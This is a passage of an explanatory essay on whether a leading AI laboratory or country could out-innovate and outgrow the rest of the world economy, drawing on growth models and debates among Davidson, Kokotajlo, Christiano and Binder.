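On Epoch AI's index, no leading American laboratory was far ahead of all the others. Google had the top score in November 2025, OpenAI overtook it in December, Google regained the lead in February and OpenAI took it back in March. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, scored slightly less than a Google model had eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark was about nine weeks behind. These models' scores differ by less than their margins of error, so their exact order means little.

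These comparisons use only public models, and Raschka warned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, a rival three months behind the public version is five months behind the private one. Rivals may hold models back too, in which case the private gap depends on how long each company waits. Holding a model back would be especially valuable if it was good at research, since the company could use it to work on its successor before anyone outside had used it.

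### Renting a researcher

A laboratory can use another company's AI without being able to build anything like it. The three mathematicians in the earlier example pay to use a model that supplies the main ideas for a proof, but they could not build such a model themselves.

A company can sell access to an AI model without revealing how it trained the model, which is an example of the trade in inputs on Hanson's list. The AI available to paying customers lags behind the company's own only by the delay between a model's first internal use and its release. That delay may be much shorter than the time a rival would need to build an equal model.

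But customers who rent AI depend on the seller, which sets the price and can keep most of its compute for its own copies of the AI. Davidson noted that a company with no close competitor would have a strong reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy its technology. If two companies were level, competition would push them to sell to anyone who paid. Renting therefore spreads innovation less reliably the further ahead one project is.

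### Three months at ten times the pace

A lag matters more when the leader is moving faster. Suppose one project automates its research and begins to progress at ten times the old pace, while its nearest rival is three months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too, the leader has spent three months at the new pace and made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old one. If both continue at the new speed, the rival remains three months behind in time, but the technical gap is ten times as large as before.

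Faster progress can change which side out-innovates the other. If software efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Eth and Davidson estimated, a three-month lead makes the leader's software 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals'. A leader with 20% of the compute and a *λ* of 0.5 then produces about 59% as much as everyone else combined. At ten times that pace, the same lead makes its software 32 times as efficient, and it produces 2.8 times as much as everyone else. If the tenfold speedup is instead applied to Tadepalli's slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, the leader's software is about ten times as efficient, and it still produces nearly 1.6 times as much.

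Slower spread of technology gives the leader a larger share of new discoveries because it delays rivals' automated researchers. This matters even though an idea still counts as the leader's after others have copied it. But the calculation assumes that compute is used only to run copies of the automated researchers. If research also needs large experiments that better software cannot replace, the leader's advantage would be smaller.

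### Does copying speed up too?

The calculation also assumes that rivals take three months to catch up however fast the world is moving. The technical gap, measured in months of progress at the old pace, is this lag multiplied by how many times faster the leader now moves. If progress and copying both become ten times as fast, the lag falls to about nine days and the gap stays at three months. If progress becomes ten times as fast but copying only three times, the lag falls to one month and the gap grows to ten months.

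Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about how quickly rivals catch up when they discussed whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo thought that people leak, spy and imitate at an ordinary human pace. If one country were progressing 100 times as fast as before, foreign engineers would still take about as long as ever to buy its latest product, take it apart and learn to make their own, and the product would be obsolete by the time they finished.

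Davidson saw no reason for this difference in speed. Goods would travel faster in such an economy, and buyers would adopt new products sooner. Copying should also be easier than inventing, because the copier has a finished product or a public description to start from. If AI makes designing something from scratch 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying by at least as much.

Kokotajlo had pictured human engineers trying to copy an AI, whereas Davidson had assumed that the leader and its followers had AIs of similar ability. Kokotajlo agreed that if countries such as Germany and Brazil had their own AI workers of that quality, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast.

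The disagreement then moved to how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo relied on AI 2027, a scenario he had helped write. In that scenario, when AI has made the leader's research 100 times as fast, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead in such a fast scenario might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. He conceded that a follower with AI that far behind might well copy too slowly to catch up.

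Davidson also argued that if software progress slows after the burst, followers will eventually get AI that is about as good, and they can use it to copy the leader's inventions. A short burst could therefore let one project out-innovate everyone else for a few months without leaving them permanently behind. Kokotajlo thought the leader would use those months to build up its industry, so that it would be too late for the others to catch up.

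Neither of them had evidence about copying by AI at close to these speeds. Followers are currently a few months behind, but leading companies regularly release models, and followers can study those models' answers. If a leader stopped releasing its models, followers would lose both the answers and the evidence of what was possible, and they would have to make up for that loss with their own AI.

### Slightly weaker AI would come first

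The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the world would enter this period with one project so far ahead. In a 2022 exchange with researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, he argued that improving AI is one kind of work among many, so as AI approaches human ability, it should become good at this work at roughly the same time as at other jobs. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research.

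AI systems would take over AI research gradually, doing some parts while people still did others. These systems would improve AI mostly by writing programs and running experiments, as people do, and other companies could use those improvements as they use today's. Christiano expected new ideas about using large models to cut the compute needed by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred. By the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year outside AI research.

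On this view, a project is unlikely to suddenly pass *k* = 1 while everyone else still relies on human researchers. Christiano thought the world as a whole had passed that threshold long ago, and that AI would speed up an existing process. He expected that just before a project had an excellent automated researcher, many others would have slightly worse ones.

The researchers at the institute answered that progress has sometimes come in jumps. Evolution produced human brains without any great change in how evolution worked, and humans soon did things that chimpanzees could not. The same brain was also suited to physics, biology and economics, which all developed within a few centuries. An AI that became able to do original science might likewise start to make discoveries in many fields at once, even if its design had changed only slightly.

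So far, research automation has looked more like the gradual progress Christiano describes. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's model research while people still supervised it, and OpenAI announced its AI research intern in the same month. Neither company had gone straight from no useful AI help to a complete automated researcher. This is evidence against a sudden start, but AI that can replace the last human researchers might still be the kind of jump that Christiano's critics expect.

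Even without a jump, progress can be fast enough for a small lag to matter. If a laboratory's research output doubles every year on fixed compute, a leader three months ahead produces about 1.2 times as much as an equally large rival. If output doubles every month, the leader produces eight times as much, even though the rival's AI would have been the best in the world three months earlier. With the same three-month lead, a leader with 20% of the compute and a *λ* of 0.5 needs output to double every three months to match everyone else combined. If software efficiency grows fourfold a year, output doubles only about once a year.

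## From a lead in AI to outgrowing the world economy

A project that did more AI research than everyone else combined would still own very little of what the world economy uses for production. The world produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year, mostly through people working with land, buildings and machines in many places. An AI could explain to the staff of a German car factory how to build better robots, but it would still need the factory, the steel and the people who know how the machines behave.

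AI companies may soon have the equivalent of plenty of workers for such jobs, but those workers couldn't build much without tools or materials. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the amount of work OpenAI's models could do was growing about tenfold a year, which might take the company from the equivalent of 10 million workers to a billion in two years.

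Revenue gives a rough idea of how far an AI company is from outgrowing the world economy. According to *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, which is still only about 0.05% of world output. If revenue kept growing at that pace, it would equal everything the world now produces in about two years. Software sales alone cannot sustain that pace for long, because customers have to produce enough with the software to justify its price.

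A project that out-innovates everyone else in AI therefore won't necessarily outgrow them, though its lead might help it do so. Tom Davidson examined how this could happen in an August 2025 analysis for Forethought, which is mostly about countries and ends with a single company. He called his conclusions tentative and did not consider war.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce still more output. He acknowledged that most economists do not expect such a large acceleration.

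Growth is "superexponential" when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson used the equation

*Y(t)* = *Y₀*/(1 − *kY₀t*)

Here *Y₀* is a country's initial output and *t* is time in years. The letter *k* is a growth constant, not Yudkowsky's *k*, which is the number of improvements that each improvement leads to. The equation implies that *dY/dt* = *kY²*, so the percentage growth rate is *kY*, which doubles when output doubles.

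If *k* is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, the larger grows at 3% a year at first and the smaller at 2%.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

The leader's output would become infinite a few months after the last row, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. But growth does not have to approach infinity for a lead to become enormous. Both countries follow the same curve, with the follower always about 17 years behind, and a 17-year lag means a much larger gap in output when growth is fast.

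Davidson gave a similar example. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. For the same reason, a three-month lead in AI software becomes more valuable when software progress speeds up.

### What happens when everyone else trades

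The example assumes that each country grows using only its own resources. But countries that trade can use one another's machines, materials and inventions. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is therefore that the larger trading bloc, rather than the larger country, should grow faster.

Suppose the leader has an output of 30 and three other countries each produce 20. If none of them trade with each other, the leader has 94% of their combined output after 33 years. If the other three trade freely with each other, they grow like one economy of 60, initially at 6% a year. After 15 years they produce 600 and the leader produces 55, so the leader's share has fallen from a third to 8%.

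A leader that cuts itself off therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson argued that a closed project loses to a large community whose members build on each other's work. In the growth model, a closed economy loses to a larger one for the same reason.

The two arguments even have the same threshold. Suppose better AI gives the leader a growth constant *m* times as large as everyone else's, and let *s* now stand for its share of world output. The leader grows faster than the others combined when

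*s·m* > 1 − *s*

which is also the condition for out-innovating in the own-share formula. With no technical advantage, *m* is 1 and the leader needs more than half. A country with a quarter of world output needs an *m* above 3, and a company with 0.05% needs about 2,000. The leader doesn't have to keep this advantage for ever. Once its own output passes half of the total, it can lose its better technology and still grow faster than the rest.

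Davidson doubted that a smaller country could use trade to come to produce more than half of world output. He reasoned that a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if it stopped trading, so it couldn't demand terms that steadily raised its share. The United States has traded for a hundred years without coming to produce most of the world's output.

A large lead in AI might allow one country to produce most of the world's output. Davidson pointed out that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about a third as much as all other countries combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, the country would produce about 72% of world output, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. Britain's example is weak support, though, because its rise took four centuries and left 92% of output elsewhere. An alliance would have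 an easier route to a majority. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

### Supply chains and copying

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on other countries for many things it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and other steps in chip production happen in other countries. Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" warned against forecasts that overlook such dependence.

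Davidson was not convinced that this would stop a leader. If all trade between the leader and the rest ended suddenly and everybody's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its majority of world output. It might recover within weeks if its economy was doubling that quickly. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a favourable deal.

His conclusion depends on everyone losing the same fraction of their production, which seems unlikely because the others can still trade with each other. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost one-third of theirs, its share would drop to 43%, below the threshold. Separating gradually avoids some of this danger but gives the others time to prepare.

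Davidson took copying more seriously and said it was the part of the analysis he was least sure about. A leader could try to prevent copying by refusing to sell its inventions, but its own companies would want to sell them. Each sale makes the seller richer but also helps the buyer's country learn from the invention, and the seller has no reason to count that against the sale.

AI would make such sales unusually profitable. The leading country would have abundant mental labour, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. Davidson expected, for example, that American AI would direct workers in existing German factories to build the first generation of advanced robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit, but an AI company with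 no competitors could charge much more.

Davidson concluded that a country or bloc with over half of world output could outgrow the rest only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought the most likely case was an American-led alliance that extended its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of a government might also make such an effort.

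Members of such an alliance might worry that some of them would later be left behind too. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government could stop its own country from splitting. A company could prevent a split even more easily, and it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. In these respects, a company is better placed than a country to outgrow the world, although it starts much smaller.

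### How fast factories could build more factories

How quickly a small leader could grow depends largely on how fast machines can make more machines. The best available estimate, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and a separate set of tables records the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

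Binder assumed that robots did all the work and that the economy put its output into expanding production. He used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together. He found that the economy could double in about a year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation involves no new technology. An ordinary economy can't grow this way because it wouldn't have the workers to staff the extra factories.

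The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder expected the long-run rate to be faster than his estimate, since factories built for robots should be more efficient than factories built for people.

In Binder's calculation, an economy grows at a constant rate however large it is, so a head start gives the leader a fixed proportional advantage. A two-year start gives two doublings, or four times the production. That would be enough for a country that began with a quarter of world output to reach 57%. But a three-month start, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model behind the leaders in December 2026, gives only 19% more production, and would give even less during the slow first doubling.

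A project that leads in AI software by a few months gains little advantage in manufacturing. To gain more, it would have to keep its lead for much longer than rivals now take to catch up, or machines would have to build copies of themselves much faster than once a year.

### One company with a trillion dollars of machines

In Davidson's company case, one company first has to gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate its research and get far ahead for a while. It could then protect its position by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would have to hold that position for months or years while fighting off competition lawsuits.

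No company was close to such a monopoly at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that even Google and Meta together owned only about a third of the world's AI compute at that time. A company seeking a monopoly would have to get a great deal of compute from other owners.

The company would next need more physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) than the rest of the world combined. Davidson put the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Nobody could buy half of that, so the company would have to build machines that make more machines, and do it before a rival developed equally good AI.

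Davidson supposed that the company starts with $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months left. If the stock doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the $400 trillion that everybody else holds. He called these assumptions generous, and expected a doubling time of about a year when AI first became able to do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

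The calculation also assumes that nobody else's capital grows. If the rest of the world rented the company's AI and doubled its own capital once a year, it would have about $673 trillion by the end, and the company would fall short even if its capital doubled every month. To prevent that growth elsewhere, the company would have to give up much of its income from selling AI.

On the other hand, owning half of the world's capital is a stricter test than producing half of its output. If a company's machines double every month, they produce new machines worth as much as themselves each month. In the fifth month the company's stock of machines would grow from $16 trillion to $32 trillion, so at today's prices its monthly output would be about twice the world's current monthly output. Such comparisons are unreliable, because prices would fall steeply as machines became abundant. Davidson's test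 suits his purpose better, because once a rival has equally good AI, whichever side has more capital can expect to grow faster.

He later added a note saying that he had considered the wrong moment. The company would need such fast machines only by the end of the burst of software progress that followed its automation of all human work. By then its AI would be much more capable, and it would have had more time for experiments with robots. A company that builds many generations of machines one after another can also learn from each before making the next, which gives it an advantage over a larger economy that makes the same number of machines all at once.

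This made the case more plausible to Davidson, though he would still bet against it. In the version he then found most plausible, a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of machines and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would finish with only $16 trillion, so its success depends almost entirely on the doubling time getting shorter.

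Keeping governments from intervening may be harder than raising the first trillion dollars. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel projected that companies would spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2024 and 2029, some $5 trillion of it borrowed. He expected so much borrowing to raise interest rates for everybody else, which he thought would add to the political pressure on governments to restrict AI. Davidson's company needs governments to stay out of the way while it turns borrowed money into an industrial base larger than theirs, but they would have obvious national security reasons to step in.

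### How small could the leader be?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious. He found it obvious that the United States could outgrow the rest of the world if it led in AI, and argued that China could too. He thought even a country as small as Israel might do so if it had a six-month lead during a very fast burst of AI progress and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Israel produces roughly half a percent of world output, so in the simple growth model it would need a growth constant about 200 times everyone else's. When Kokotajlo tried to fill in the details, he first gave Israel 5% of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much, then admitted that the Americans would probably catch up quickly. To continue, he simply assumed that they would need six more months. His admission shows that a technical lead is hard to keep against a much larger rival, even on his own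 view of how fast AI would improve.

In Kokotajlo's plan, the leader could rely on trade at first. It would sell software, drugs, films and video games to the rest of the world and spend the money on minerals, labour and factories, while keeping its best AI and robots for itself. Once its robot industry could grow without outside help, it could stop trading, and the money it had paid others would no longer buy them much of importance. Kokotajlo thought a single company might manage this as well as a country could.

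Davidson replied that the companies with the necessary equipment might demand a large part of the gains. ASML could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the runner-up to develop equally good AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. But ASML keeps some of its secrets on machines with no internet connection and some in its engineers' heads. Its factories also took many years of its suppliers' output to build. Davidson expected a replacement to take many months even with superb AI, which could use up the entire lead.

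Davidson accepted that an actor could outgrow everyone else if it gained more than half of the world's useful capital within six months of the software burst. He doubted that the number of machines would double in less than three months so soon after the burst. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to begin while software was still improving, and put the chance that AI could design and build microscopic self-copying machines in under three months at between 5% and 50%. Experience with ordinary factories neither supports that possibility nor rules it out.

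Kokotajlo's strongest point may be that the leader could sabotage its rivals. If nobody else could develop comparable AI for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting, and the leader would have time for many more doublings. Davidson agreed that this would be a massive advantage. But the leader would then be winning through sabotage as well as faster production.

### Decisive power in one field

A project that never produces half of the world's output might still gain enough power in one field, most obviously the military, to overrule everybody else. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year technical lead, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is about how long countries have recently taken to double their output.

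The comparison holds only if the extra output comes with new inventions. In Binder's calculation, an economy doubles by making more of the machines it already has, so it would have twice as many weapons but no better ones. Kokotajlo's version relies on faster research. If progress were 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress in military technology, and he thought a lead of 20 to 40 years had been enough for a small country to defeat a large one.

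Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that these arguments neglect nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot simply impose its will on either. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer opponent from attacking. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight. A leader in AI might eventually find a way to disable an opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, but general economic growth does not guarantee that ability.

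Cyber operations need much less industry than conventional war. An AI that finds weaknesses in software can attack distant computers from its own data centre, so a project could turn a lead in AI into power almost at once. Binder reports that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, days after Anthropic released the model. Open-weight models trail the leading models further in hacking than on general tests, so a leader would have longer to use its advantage. It could use cyberattacks to damage rival laboratories and keep the monopoly that Davidson's company needs.

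Power gained this way could also outlast the technical lead. Davidson noted that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was temporarily far ahead could claim most of the solar system's resources, leaving its rivals much less to grow with by the time they caught up.

Others would probably try to stop a project before it got that far. In 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Anthropic's chief executive thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Webull reported that an Anthropic employee called this "completely false". *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* treats the possibility as a race between the leader and a coalition of everyone it threatens. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, then slowed enough for their enemies to unite, as the United States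 and the Soviet Union did against Germany despite their differences. A coalition can stop the leader without matching its research, by cutting off its chips and electricity or seizing its data centres. The post judged in August 2026 that Anthropic's rivals and governments together were still stronger than Anthropic.
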